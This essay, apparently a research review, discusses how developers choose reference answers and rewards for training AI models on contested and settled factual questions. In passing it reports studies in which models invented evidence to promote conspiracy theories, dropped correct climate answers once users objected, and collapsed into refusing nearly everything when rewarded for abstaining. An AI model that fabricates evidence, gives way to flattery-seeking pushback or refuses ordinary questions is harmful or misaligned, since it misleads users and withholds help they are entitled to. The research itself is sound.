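Philosophers of education still disagree about how widely the criterion applies. In *Revisited*, Hand surveys the objections made since 2008 and defends the criterion against one about values. Tillson (2017), in *When to Teach for Belief*, keeps it for "momentous propositions" but rejects two of Hand's main arguments for it. Tillson (2023) argues in *On Deciding The Aims and Content of Public Schooling* that schools should promote confidence in proportion to the evidence and give priority to matters on which a wrong belief is harmful. His example is whether masks reduce the spread of airborne viruses. He is answering critics who hold that what schools teach, and the reasons for teaching it, must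 be acceptable to all politically reasonable citizens. Critics who took a similar view of AI models would want more than expert approval for the reference answers.

### Consensus rules already in use

Google applies a version of the consensus view to its search engine. According to Google's *An overview of our rater guidelines for Search*, more than 10,000 people worldwide rate the quality of search results using common guidelines, and the company uses their ratings to decide whether changes improve the search engine. The guidelines set a higher standard for topics that could affect someone's health, money or safety, or the welfare of society, which Google calls "Your Money or Your Life". Google instructs raters to give the lowest rating to pages with harmful claims that contradict well-established expert consensus.

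Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Quality Raters Guidelines Gains AI Overview & YMYL Definitions* (2025) reports that a September 2025 revision clarified the rules for these topics and brought the guidelines to 182 pages. The revision also added examples for AI Overviews, the summaries that Google's model writes for search users, so raters have begun to apply search-quality rules to model-written text.

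Google's rule is usefully one-sided because it penalises a harmful page for contradicting a consensus but does not require every page to take a position where no consensus exists. A developer could design a training reward the same way, penalising a model for contradicting a well-established answer and giving no verifier score on other questions. Someone would still have to decide which answers are well established, and most of Google's raters are not specialists in the topics they rate.

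Under Wikipedia's neutral point of view policy, editors state uncontested facts plainly and attribute contested claims to whoever makes them. They also follow the principle of due weight, giving each view space in proportion to its prominence in reliable published sources. A view with very few supporters may get no space outside an article about that view, so the article on the Earth need not discuss people who think it is flat.

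These rules matter for training because developers use Wikipedia as evidence. An article on eggs can attribute one finding to one group of researchers and a contrary finding to another, but a true-or-false checker such as FLAME's loses those attributions.

### What an instruction to be accurate can do

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) offers some of the best evidence that the standard of accuracy a model uses affects what people believe. In four experiments with 3,996 American adults, each person named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. They then discussed it with a model that the researchers had told to argue for or against it, and rated their belief again.

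The standard version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was allowed to invent evidence, raised belief by 11.9 points when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.9 when it argued against. A version without safeguards produced similar shifts. People also rated the model's arguments as stronger when it was promoting the theory. The model was not clearly better at moving average belief toward the truth than away from it, so the public cannot be relied on to catch errors introduced in training.

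In the third experiment, Costello and colleagues no longer allowed GPT-4o to invent evidence and told it to use only accurate and truthful arguments. The rise in belief when the model argued for a conspiracy theory shrank to 4.6 points, while the fall when it argued against one stayed at 11.0. The share of false claims in the arguments for conspiracy theories dropped from 22.8% to 5.9%. In about 15% of the conversations where the model was told to argue for a theory, it did not do so, and it often ended up arguing against the theory as it set out the facts. The comparison with the earlier experiments is weaker than a randomised one, because the researchers recruited participants separately for each experiment and did not preregister the third, but the difference is large.

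The fourth experiment used four newer models, which were again allowed to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief substantially when told to. GPT-5.2 mostly refused or argued the other side, and belief fell by 14.0 points. Evidently, a developer can build a preference for accuracy into a model firmly enough that a user's instruction does not remove it.

All this depends on who decides what is accurate. Costello and colleagues had another model, Perplexity's Sonar Pro, search the web and score each claim's accuracy from 0 to 100. Earlier work had found that its verdicts tend to match those of professional fact-checkers. The same method rated 91% of the participants' theories false and 2% true. The 18 topics included the hypothesis that Covid-19 came from a laboratory, as well as claims that the moon landing was a hoax and that 9/11 was an inside job. Agreement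 with fact-checkers is a good enough measure of truth for the moon landing, but for the laboratory hypothesis it measures only agreement with the current view among the web's more trusted sources.

The experiments also show a weakness in checking claims one at a time. In the third experiment, arguments for conspiracy theories raised belief by about 5 points even in the most accurate conversations, because a model can choose true facts and leave out their context. A verifier that scored each sentence separately would rate such an answer highly. Expert consensus has an advantage as the reference answer because it is usually about the overall conclusion, which the selected facts distort.

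### Agreement that has other causes

The main objection to the consensus view is that experts can agree for reasons that have little to do with the truth. Soviet biologists accepted Trofim Lysenko's theory of adaptation when dissenters risked the Gulag. Funding can also influence experts, though less visibly. Goldman cites a study of economic analyses of new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of the analyses sponsored by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with only 5% of those sponsored by drug companies.

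Miller's *When is consensus knowledge based?* describes how leading geneticists concealed major disagreements about safe doses when they drafted a 1956 report on atomic radiation for the US National Academy of Sciences. They feared that physicists would otherwise take over the subject, and they thought the public could not cope with scientific uncertainty. This should worry anyone who relies on official reports, because someone collecting reference answers that year would have found a unanimous statement from a leading scientific body.

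Miller replies that a consensus counts as evidence when shared knowledge explains it better than luck, circumstances that mislead everyone, or motives unrelated to the truth. He proposes three conditions, which a consensus can meet to varying degrees.

- **Social calibration.** The parties use the same standards of evidence and basic concepts, so that they are really agreeing about the same thing. A 1994 United Nations document on population arguably fails, because countries could sign it while reading phrases such as "family planning" differently.
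- **Apparent consilience of evidence.** Several different kinds of evidence all seem to support the conclusion, and nobody is ignoring or suppressing evidence against it.
- **Social diversity.** The people who agree differ in background, interests and sources of money.

Miller defends the last condition by imagining that population and chemical studies all found passive smoking harmless, and that we then learned tobacco companies had helped fund every one. The evidence would look as consistent as before, but the funding would explain the agreement better than knowledge would.

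A consensus that fails these conditions may still be correct. But Miller argues that the agreement then adds no reason to believe the conclusion beyond the evidence itself, and a developer who cannot assess that evidence has no basis for judging whether the conclusion is true.

The conditions separate the easy questions in this debate from the hard ones fairly well. The claim that the Earth is round meets all three. The egg question fails most clearly on consilience. Feeding trials show that dietary cholesterol can raise blood cholesterol, but long-running population studies disagree about whether people who eat eggs in moderation have more heart disease. Researchers also disagree about how much weight such studies deserve, which weakens calibration, and egg producers have funded some of the work.

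The question of SARS-CoV-2's origin meets the conditions less well. Virologists, epidemiologists and intelligence analysts work to different standards of proof, so even in a joint statement they might mean different things by "likely". The doubts about withheld records and interested parties also make the other two conditions harder to meet. Under Miller's conditions, neither question should have a yes-or-no reference answer, even if an official body has issued one.

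This kind of screening would have been harder for stomach ulcers. For about thirty years from the mid-1950s, doctors agreed that excess acid caused ulcers, while a few researchers correctly blamed bacteria. Miller traces the mistake to several independent causes that all happened to favor the acid theory. A prominent scientist had apparently refuted the bacterial theory in 1954, accepted physiology implied that bacteria could not survive in the stomach, and drug companies earned more from long-term antacids than they would have from a single course of antibiotics. The mistake did not require a conspiracy, and counting more doctors' opinions would not have helped.

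A reviewer applying Miller's conditions in 1975 might have noticed the commercial interest and the neglected evidence for a bacterial cause. Anderson's tests would have favoured the consensus. She gives most weight to the leaders of a field and advises outsiders to accept a consensus despite a handful of dissenters, and the supporters of the bacterial theory were few, of low status and far from the main centres of research. Outsiders can have trouble distinguishing a case like climate change, where her advice is right, from one like ulcers, where it is wrong.

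The screening also takes far more work than the filters developers now use, which check whether an answer is short and matchable but not who funded the research behind it. A developer could screen a few thousand important prompts this way, but not millions. The developer would also have to decide how much diversity or consistency is enough, because Miller sets no threshold. He leaves open whether consensuses that meet his conditions are common or rare in science.

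## The case for verifying only what needs no trusted authority

A developer who can't reliably tell a sound consensus from a mistaken one, like the acid theory of ulcers, could stop using consensus as a reference answer. On this narrow view, a verifier should score an answer only if someone can check it by redoing a calculation, running a test, consulting a record that nobody seriously disputes, or waiting to see what happens. Developers would not use verifiers for any other questions, including many on which experts agree.

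The main attraction of this approach is that no agency's or panel's current position becomes ground truth. Errors are also easier to correct, because no one needs credentials to prove that something is wrong.

Records are the weakest part of the rule, because they still rest on testimony. The best candidates log events that people witnessed, such as the score of a match or the date a parliament passed a law. Temperature readings are records too, but scientists infer the cause of global warming from many measurements and a good deal of physics, so a strict reading of the rule would leave that cause out. Questions about eggs, the origin of SARS-CoV-2 and the legality of euthanasia also stay out. The shape of the Earth gets in only if the developer ignores the people who dispute it, which takes some judgement about whose objections count.

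### Questions with one indisputable answer

OpenAI had to choose questions of roughly this kind for SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions that it released in 2024. In *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) wanted each question to have "a single, indisputable answer" so that grading would be easy. *HalluLens* (2025), which introduces another test of factual accuracy, adds that evidence had to support the answer and that the answer should not change over time. The last criterion excludes the number of known moons of Saturn, which rises as astronomers find more, and a health agency's current advice about eggs.

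SimpleQA is a test, but a developer could use the same criteria to choose training questions. It also gives some credit for abstention. A grader marks each answer correct, incorrect or not attempted, and the final score is the harmonic mean of two shares: correct answers among all questions, and correct answers among those attempted. For N questions, A attempts and C correct answers, this works out as:

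F = 2C / (N + A)

A model that answers all of 100 questions and gets 40 right scores 40%. If it instead declines the 50 it is least sure of and gets 35 of the other 50 right, it scores about 47%. Guessing still helps fairly often, though, because one more attempt raises the expected score whenever its chance of being right is more than half the current score. A model scoring 56%, for example, gains from any guess with a better than 28% chance of being right.

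Even these questions needed a good deal of repair. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) reports incorrect labels, repeated questions and too many questions on some topics. The researchers reconciled conflicting sources, cut the set from 4,326 questions to 1,000 and improved the grading model's instructions. They removed many questions to avoid repetition and balance the topics, so the size of the cut is not an error rate. But conflicting sources are awkward for a test that admits only indisputable answers, because someone at Google had to decide which source to believe or drop the question.

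### Letting events supply the answer

Forecasting questions avoid part of this problem because nobody needs to know the answer when writing them. The model outputs a probability, and whether the event happens becomes the reference answer.

Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a website where people bet on future events. The events were already over, so the team picked a random date while each question was still open and gave the model only news headlines from before that date. The model answered with a probability p and received this reward, where y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

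R = −(p − y)²

This is a proper scoring rule, which means that forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they actually believe. If an event has a 70% chance of happening, the expected penalty is 0.21 for a forecast of 70%, 0.25 for a forecast of 50% and 0.30 for a forecast of 100%. An ordinary verifier would instead give the best expected score to a plain "yes".

On 1,265 later questions, the best version of the model had an average penalty of 0.190, compared with 0.215 before training and 0.202 for OpenAI's much larger o1. That version had trained on another 100,000 automatically generated questions and combined seven forecasts for each test question. Polymarket's prices did considerably better, at 0.151.

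A standard training method samples several forecasts for each question and divides their rewards by how widely those rewards vary. This shrinks the extra penalty for a confident mistake. When Turtel and colleagues trained a model this way, 39.3% of its forecasts were in the bottom or top tenth of the scale. When they dropped the division, the share fell to 7.9%, although some answers then drifted into gibberish. *AlphaBet* (2026), a more recent project on forecasting agents, concludes more generally that a proper scoring rule doesn't guarantee honest probabilities, because the training update can distort the incentive.

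A second study, *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026), used a similar logarithmic reward and 5,120 training questions generated from news articles. Turtel and colleagues work at Lightning Rod Labs, which sells the method, but they tested it partly on 293 questions written by people for the forecasting site Metaculus. On those questions, the average squared error of a 32-billion-parameter model fell from 0.247 to 0.179 after training. A model seven times larger, without this training, scored 0.211. *FutureWorld* (2026) applies the method to live events instead of past ones. Its system generates about 2,000 questions a day, stores the model's predictions and computes the rewards once the answers are known. Three open models improved over successive days of training.

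Someone, or some model, still has to decide whether an event happened. One of the Polymarket questions asked whether Donald Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times during a press appearance with Emmanuel Macron. Somebody had to decide whether "Ukrainian" counted and which recording or transcript to use. In *Future-as-Label*, the resolver was a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which read later articles and decided whether each event had happened. The team discarded any case that could not be resolved with high confidence, so training used only events with fairly clear outcomes.

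The resolver had no access to the forecasts, so its rulings could not be biased toward them, and Turtel and colleagues argue that its errors add only noise. That is right for random errors, but if the resolver always counted an announced ceasefire as a ceasefire, the model would learn to predict announcements. A wrong ruling can also bring a large penalty under the logarithmic reward. The penalty for a 95% forecast is about 0.05 if the resolver rules that the event happened and about 3.0 if it rules that it didn't.

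Forecasting can address some contested questions indirectly. A developer could ask a model whether a trial now under way will find more heart disease among people who eat eggs every day, and the result would be real evidence. The developer could also ask whether the next dietary guidelines will set a limit on eggs. This relies on an authority again, but it is less harmful than storing the authority's view as fact, because a model can predict a committee's recommendation without endorsing it. For the origin of SARS-CoV-2, forecasts could cover the release of documents or a change in an agency's assessment, but not the origin itself, which is in the past.

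### Wrong answers to closed questions

Restricting verifiers to closed questions doesn't ensure that the stored answers are right. The best-documented example is *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a test of 2,500 very difficult questions. Phan, Gatti and colleagues asked for precise questions with one objectively correct answer and kept only those that leading models had failed. Reviewers did not have to verify the full reasoning behind an answer if that would take more than five minutes.

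In July 2025 FutureHouse, which builds AI systems for searching scientific literature, published an audit of the exam's chemistry and biology questions. According to *About accuracy in Humanity’s Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025), an AI literature agent called Crow and independent specialists checked the official answers to 321 text-only questions against published research. The research directly contradicted about 30% of the answers and supported about 50%. The remaining 20% depended on interpretation.

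One question asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, as a share of all terrestrial matter. The official answer was oganesson, of which laboratories have made only a handful of atoms. FutureHouse objected that chemists predict oganesson would be a solid and that published tables of Earth's noble gases leave it out. Another question asked how long a single-dose ampoule remains usable once opened in a sterile environment. The official answer was one hour, based on a US pharmacy standard, but FutureHouse and an outside expert read that limit as applying only to vials. The answer should have been easy to check because the standard is public, but the question's writer appears to have misread it.

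Phan and colleagues responded with their own reviews and added the results to their paper. They found expert disagreement on 15.4% of questions across the exam and on about 18% in a sample from biology, chemistry and health. The second figure rose to 25% when a single dissenting expert was enough to flag a question, a rule they consider close to FutureHouse's approach. Much of the gap between the two teams' figures therefore comes from how each counted dissent. Phan and colleagues also argued that such disagreement is normal in expert-level tests, and announced a version they would keep updating. That is a reasonable defence of a test, but even 15% is a high rate of disagreement for a verifier's reference answers.

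Keeping only questions that models fail probably increased the share of faulty ones. Suppose that 5% of submitted questions have a wrong stored answer, and that models answer 90% of the others correctly. The rule discards most of the sound questions but almost none of the faulty ones, because a model that answers a faulty question correctly appears to have failed it. About a third of the surviving questions would then be faulty. SimpleQA also selected questions that a model had failed, which may explain some of its wrong labels. An ordinary training set would usually contain fewer such errors.

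Zhai, Wang and colleagues at Alibaba ran a larger check in *HLE-Verified* (2026), combining expert review with repeated attempts by several models. Of the 2,500 questions, they passed 668 unchanged and corrected 1,143, some of which had faults only in the explanation. They marked the other 689 as uncertain because settling them would require an authoritative outside reference, agreement that experts had not reached, or knowledge that the reviewers lacked. On the text questions where they had corrected the wording or the answer, GPT-5.2's score rose from 14.4% to 52.5%. Models helped identify the suspect questions, so their agreement with the corrections is not fully independent evidence.

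The pattern across subjects gives the narrow view some support. Among the mathematics questions that failed the first check, reviewers judged 59.6% of the stored answers right and 36.8% wrong, leaving very few undecided. In engineering, the humanities and social science, they could confirm fewer than 30% and remained uncertain about most of the rest. Physics was nearly as bad. Reviewers can usually find and fix the many mistakes in mathematical answer keys.

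### Settled facts without a verifier

When a question is kept from a verifier, a preference model still scores the answer, and raters may reward agreement with the user. In November 2026, UNESCO (the United Nations agency for education and science) and University College London published *Can We Trust AI on Climate?*, a study of climate questions that gives some idea of how firmly current models stick to settled facts.

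Global Issues' *AI gets climate science right* (2026) reports that the best models answered 88% to 96% of textbook-style climate questions correctly. The researchers then challenged correct answers from 15 models, first by simply disagreeing, then by claiming to be experts, and finally by presenting made-up evidence. All 15 models abandoned some correct answers, and some endorsed the claim that carbon dioxide is not the main driver of climate change. About eight in ten of these changes came at the first objection. InternetUA's *ШІ може поширювати неправдиву інформацію про зміну клімату* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the study, reports that accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points across the 15 models.

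These results suggest that a model can have the right answer and still abandon it for no good reason. They do not show that routing was the cause, because the researchers tested only finished models and did not compare models trained with and without a verifier for climate questions. Some of the 15 models may well have been trained on verified climate questions. A verifier that scores only the first answer wouldn't necessarily help, because the model abandons the right answer after the user objects.

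A defender of the narrow rule could address much of this without asking a climatologist. A program can ask the model the same question twice, adding only "I don't think that's right" the second time, and penalise the model if its answer changes. This check needs no reference answer, and it targets the first objection, where most of the changes occurred. It would not help when a user offers fabricated evidence, since the model then has to judge whether the evidence is sound. It would also reward a model for sticking to a mistake. So the check could protect a correct belief about carbon dioxide only if the model already had one.

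### How much the rule leaves out

*Future-as-Label* describes existing verifiable rewards as confined to "a narrow class of problems". The two collections of questions discussed earlier give a rough sense of how narrow. Ma and colleagues kept only about a fifth of their web questions as having a clear short answer, and FLAME's classifier marked about a third of its prompts as fact-based. Many of the others were requests for stories or advice, where checking truth matters less. Neither collection is a sample of what people ask chatbots today, so these figures cannot show precisely what share of ordinary use has checkable answers.

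The share of prompts also understates the problem, because one answer often mixes claims the rule covers with claims it doesn't. Someone who asks about eating eggs after a heart attack might get an answer containing all of these claims:

| Claim in the answer | What could check it | Allowed under the narrow rule? |
|---|---|---|
| How much cholesterol an egg contains | A laboratory measurement | Yes |
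| What a particular study reported | The published paper | Yes |
| What a trial under way will find | The result, when it appears | Yes, but only later |
| Whether eggs raise the risk of heart disease | Expert judgement of all the evidence | No |
| Whether this person should eat fewer eggs | That judgement, plus what the person cares about | No |

The patient mostly wants to know the last two. Verifying the first three would still help by preventing invented figures and misquoted studies. But a model can report every study accurately and still mislead by its choice of studies, as the experiments with conspiracy theories showed.

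Leaving the conclusion about eggs unverified is defensible, because the evidence doesn't settle it. But the question of whether smoking causes lung cancer belongs in the same row of the table. Doctors know that it does from decades of studies that a private person cannot repeat, and no single calculation, record or future event establishes it. A developer who applied the rule strictly would have to leave both questions to a preference model.

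## The case for graded confidence labels and a contested category

A reference answer can also record how strong the evidence is. A developer could store "smoking causes lung cancer" with a confidence of 0.999 and "eating an egg a day raises the risk of heart disease" with, say, 0.3. A verifier could then score answers to both questions without teaching the model that the two claims are equally well established.

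Supporters of this view can choose between graded labels and a contested category. A graded label stores the reference answer as a probability, and the model scores highest by reporting the same probability. A contested category keeps the labels as words but adds at least one label to "true" and "false" for questions that the evidence leaves open.

### Rewarding a stated probability

Suppose the label gives a claim a probability q of being true, and the model reports a probability p. The Brier reward, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, is 1 minus the squared penalty that the forecasting projects used. The claim is true with probability q and false with probability 1 − q, so the expected reward is:

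R(p) = 1 − [q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²]

Multiplying this out and regrouping the terms gives:

R(p) = 1 − q(1 − q) − (p − q)²

The model's report affects only the last term, which is zero when p = q. Any other report lowers the reward. The term q(1 − q) is the penalty due to uncertainty, and it is the same whatever the model reports.

The table shows the rewards for three reports on one claim. The first reward column uses a graded label of 0.7. The second uses a hard label, which a developer gets by rounding 0.7 up to "true". The last shows what the same reports would score if new evidence later reversed the answer.

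| Model's report | Label 0.7 | Label 1 | Label 0, after a reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.7 | 0.79 | 0.91 | 0.51 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

With the same evidence, a model scores best by reporting 0.7 under the graded label but by reporting certainty under the hard label, where any lower confidence reduces its score. If 30 of 100 such claims turn out to be false, a model that was certain of all of them would score 70 points against the corrected labels, and a model that reported 0.7 each time would score 79. Training doesn't rescore the model after a label is reversed, so the certain model stays certain until someone retrains it.

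An ordinary verifier would make no use of a graded label, because it scores answers 1 or 0 and so rewards a plain "true" most. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) predicts that such a reward will produce overconfidence.

It also describes a small fix. The program picks one option at random according to the model's own probabilities, then gives a reward of 1 − p if that option is right and −p if it is wrong, where p is the probability the model gave it. At 95%, a right answer gets a reward of only 0.05, while a wrong one gets −0.95. On average, the resulting updates push the model in the same direction as training on the Brier score would.

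The forecasting projects could wait for events to supply the truth. For eggs, someone has to write down q.

### Calibration against hard labels

Most experiments on stated confidence have used hard labels. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model to give an answer followed by its confidence, c, that the answer was correct. The reward takes the usual score of 1 or 0, here called z, and subtracts a Brier penalty:

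R = z − (c − z)²

A correct answer given with 90% confidence earns a reward of 0.99. A wrong answer earns −0.81 at 90% confidence and −0.01 at 10%. If an answer has probability p of being correct and the model states that probability as its confidence, the expected reward is p². This grows with p, so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be correct and stating its real confidence in it. It would earn less by giving an answer it knows to be wrong, even if it were honest about its low confidence.

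Damani and colleagues tested this on a 7-billion-parameter model with 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, where each answer depends on two paragraphs of text. They removed one paragraph from a third of the questions and both from another third, so the model often lacked information it needed. A model trained with the ordinary reward had a calibration error of 0.37, meaning that its stated confidence differed from its accuracy by about 37 percentage points on average. The new reward reduced the error to 0.03, and accuracy hardly changed (62.1%, compared with 63.0% for the ordinary reward).

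On six other sets of questions, training with the ordinary reward raised the model's calibration error from 0.40 to 0.46, while training with the new reward lowered it to 0.21. That is a real improvement, but a model whose confidence is off by 21 points on unfamiliar questions still needs monitoring.

The balance between the two parts of the reward matters a great deal. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained small models with several versions of the reward in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*. When they rewarded calibration alone, accuracy fell almost to zero, because the model could score perfectly by answering "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

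Doubling the Brier penalty also caused problems. The expected reward for an honest answer becomes p(2p − 1), where p is the probability that the answer is correct. This is negative whenever p is below one half, so the model gets a higher reward by giving up on harder questions. On a version of HotpotQA, accuracy fell from 62.7% to 53.0% on the easiest questions and from 21.0% to 9.6% on the hardest. On one set of mathematics problems, the model almost entirely stopped giving correct answers.

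*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that a model learns only from the confidence values it happens to produce during training. If it nearly always writes "95%", even a well-designed reward can rarely reinforce "30%".

These experiments have a more basic limitation for contested questions. The reward compares confidence with a match to the stored answer, so the model learns how likely it is to agree with the answer key. Suppose the key comes from experts who are right about 90% of a group of yes-or-no questions, and a model reproduces their answers 99% of the time. If the model is perfectly calibrated to the key, it will report 99% confidence and have a measured calibration error of zero. But it will be right only about 89% of the time if its slips are unrelated to the experts' mistakes.

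No test against the same answer key can reveal that gap. A model trained this way on the medical textbooks of 1975 would have been very well calibrated, by this measure, on the claim that stomach acid causes ulcers, which researchers later revised. Tan and colleagues acknowledge a related problem, that grading errors may affect the model's confidence. A graded label of 0.9 would close the gap in the example only if somebody knew to assign it.

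### Paying a model to abstain

A developer can reward caution without asking the model to state its confidence as a number. KnowRL, one of the five methods that Amatya and colleagues reproduced, gives +2 for a correct answer, +1 for openly declining to answer and −1 for a wrong answer. An answer with probability p of being correct scores 2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1 on average, which exceeds the 1 point for declining only when p is above two thirds.

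Tan and colleagues describe a scoring scheme by Adam Kalai and co-workers with an adjustable confidence threshold, t. A correct answer scores 1, abstaining scores 0 and a wrong answer scores −t/(1 − t), so answering is worthwhile only when confidence is above t. A threshold of 75% needs a penalty of 3, and a threshold of 90% needs a penalty of 9. A developer might want the 90% threshold for drug doses and a much lower one for film trivia.

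The abstention and confidence rewards are closely related, because a model that states its confidence is in effect choosing whether to answer or abstain at every threshold at once. Tan and colleagues prove that adding up the abstention rewards over all thresholds gives a confidence reward that a model cannot exploit by answering wrongly on purpose. If each threshold t has a weight of 2(1 − t), the total is exactly the reward that Damani and colleagues used.

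Critics object that a model rewarded for abstaining will hedge on everything, including the shape of the Earth. This can happen. When Amatya and colleagues trained with KnowRL's published learning rate, or skipped its preparatory stage of imitation, every run collapsed into refusals. A run with the preparatory stage and a different rate did not collapse, but KnowRL's released model declines most SimpleQA questions. *UCPO*, a newer training method, is designed to prevent such imbalances by scoring definite and uncertain answers separately and adjusting the reward for uncertainty as the model improves.

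Graded labels are better at discouraging blanket hedging. A report of 50% earns 0.75 whatever the truth is, while a confident and correct report on a settled question earns 1, so a model that hedges loses a quarter of a point on every settled question. It loses almost nothing on questions with labels near 0.5, and a training set made up mostly of contested questions would therefore teach it to answer 50% to everything. A developer should include plenty of settled questions.

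An abstention reward also has the same flaw as calibration against hard labels. A model that has learned the stored answer "no" on eggs is far more than two thirds sure of matching it, so it gets the most reward by saying "no". To teach a model that the experts are unsure, the label has to record their uncertainty.

### A fourth label for fact-checkers

Researchers in automated fact-checking have tried a contested category for several years. *AVeriTeC* (2023) is a collection of 4,568 real claims with evidence from the web. Earlier collections labelled a claim as supported, refuted or lacking enough evidence, and AVeriTeC added a fourth label, "conflicting evidence/cherry-picking".

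*OpenFC* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) uses the extra label "conflicting" when credible and relevant evidence both supports and contradicts a claim and nothing resolves the conflict. The other extra label, "not enough information", means that the evidence doesn't justify any other verdict. A probability of 0.5 wouldn't distinguish these situations, which call for different responses. A user may want to wait for a study if told that nobody has studied a question, but may want to know why if told that good studies disagree.

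The early results were discouraging. In a 2024 competition, *AIC CTU system at AVeriTeC* (2024) scored close to zero on conflicting claims, and a classifier built specially for them failed to learn the task. Fewer than 7% of the training claims had that label. Another entrant, *Multi-hop Evidence Pursuit Meets the Web* (2024), found that offering all four labels cut accuracy on a sample from 72.0% to 41.5%. Because the two extra labels were rare, the team concluded that it was always best to guess one of the other two. This was sensible under the competition's scoring, and a model in training responds to the same incentive.

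Systems trained by reinforcement learning have done better overall. In *From Verdict to Process*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) gave their system a reward of 1 for each verdict that matched the stored label, plus rewards for good intermediate steps, and it reached an accuracy of about 70%. They do not break that figure down by label, so it is unclear whether the system learned to use the two rare extra labels. A fact-checker that never used them but got every other claim right would still score 85.4% on the 500 test claims.

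Wang and colleagues do give a breakdown. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model, partly on AVeriTeC's training claims, to search the web, read pages and decide when to stop. They also tested it on Climate-FEVER, a set of 1,535 climate claims not used in training. Climate-FEVER's fourth label, "disputed", is for claims with both supporting and refuting evidence. The scores below are F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, out of 100.

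| Correct label | AVeriTeC | Climate-FEVER |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | 79.1 | 72.1 |
| Refuted | 84.3 | 58.0 |
| Not enough information | 19.1 | 10.7 |
| Conflicting or disputed | 26.4 | 16.2 |

The model correctly labelled 10 of AVeriTeC's 38 conflicting test claims and 4 of the 35 that lacked enough information. On Climate-FEVER, it correctly labelled about one in eight disputed claims.

Training is part of the cause. Wang and colleagues took a model that had learned by imitation and found that standard reinforcement learning raised its accuracy on AVeriTeC from 66.2% to 71.6%. The average of its four F1 scores fell from 46.5 to 37.8 because it got worse at the rarer verdicts. They then multiplied the training signal by 1.2 for conflicting claims and by 1.5 for claims without enough information, and added a reward for efficient searching. Accuracy rose to 75.4% and the average F1 to 52.2.

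Much of the rest seems to come from a shortage of training examples. On QuanTemp++, a collection of numerical claims, the same model reached an F1 of 75.9 for conflicting evidence. Its training pool for reinforcement learning included 1,523 conflicting claims from that collection and only 194 from AVeriTeC. Conflicts over numbers may also be easier to spot, but the comparison suggests that models can learn to use a contested category if developers supply enough examples.

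For the egg question, the most relevant test is HealthFC, a set of 750 health claims that medical experts judged against systematic reviews and clinical trials. The experts found too little evidence for a verdict on 423 of them, more than half. Wang and colleagues' model correctly labelled about 40% of those claims as lacking enough evidence. Without web access, GPT-5.4 did so for 60% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for only 3%. Such large differences suggest that how often a model leaves a health question open depends heavily on how its developer trained it.

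### When a model sees the conflict and still picks a side

A model might miss a conflict because it failed to find half of the evidence. To rule that out, *Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, 2026) gave models the evidence that AVeriTeC's annotators had collected. The prompt explained the "conflicting" label in detail, instructed the models not to force a mixed case into a one-sided verdict, and included three worked examples.

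Four recent models still picked a side on 21.3% to 48.0% of 150 claims with that label. Under a neutral prompt that only named the four options, the range was 59% to 64%. The detailed instructions made the models somewhat more cautious, but also led them to call a few more one-sided claims conflicting. Mistral Small 4, which picked a side least often, called 18% of the one-sided claims conflicting.

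Xu then showed each model the same claim and evidence in a fresh conversation and asked only whether the evidence conflicted. GPT-5.6 Terra detected the conflict in 29 of the 44 cases where it had earlier picked a side, and Claude Sonnet 5 in 28 of 45. In most of these cases, then, the two models could detect the conflict but had still picked a side. Models trained to commit to an answer would be expected to do this, although Xu did not test that explanation.

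One of Xu's examples, the claim that face masks cause hypoxia (a shortage of oxygen), shows how hard these labels are to assign. The evidence refutes the claim for healthy people, but there is a qualification about patients with lung disease who wear N95 masks for long periods. AVeriTeC labels the evidence as conflicting, while a panel of three models labeled the claim refuted with an average confidence of 0.96. A doctor might reasonably agree with the panel and mention the exception. AVeriTeC's annotators agreed fairly well across all four labels, with a kappa of 0.619, but AVeriTeC reports no separate figure for the conflicting class, and Xu did not complete a planned human review of it. Some of the models' apparent errors may therefore be errors in the labels.

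Climate-FEVER raises the same doubt. Each claim comes with five passages from Wikipedia and counts as disputed when some passages support it and others refute it. Two passages may disagree because they cover different decades or regions, even when climatologists do not. A developer who took "disputed" to mean "experts disagree" would build false balance into the labels.

### Where the probabilities would come from

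Several professions already grade their confidence, so a developer would not have to invent every number. Many medical guideline panels use GRADE, which rates the certainty of a body of evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high and evidence from observational studies starts at low. Reviewers lower the rating for problems such as bias or inconsistent results, and can raise it when an effect is very large or grows with the dose.

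GRADE handles the smoking question sensibly. There are no randomized trials of long-term smoking, so the evidence starts with a low rating, but the effect is huge and rises with the number of cigarettes, which justifies a higher one. Population studies of eggs also start low, and they show no comparable effect that would justify raising their rating. But a GRADE rating describes how much reviewers trust an estimate of an effect, and there is no official way to convert it into the probability that a claim is true. A developer could look up what share of past conclusions rated "moderate" held up in later trials, and use that as q.

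The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for governments, and the US intelligence agencies both assign numbers to words that express likelihood, but their numbers differ.

| Term | IPCC | US intelligence agencies |
|---|---|---|
| Very likely | 90–100% | 80–95% |
| Likely | 66–100% | 55–80% |
| About even | 33–66% | 45–55% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | 20–45% |
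| Very unlikely | 0–10% | 5–20% |

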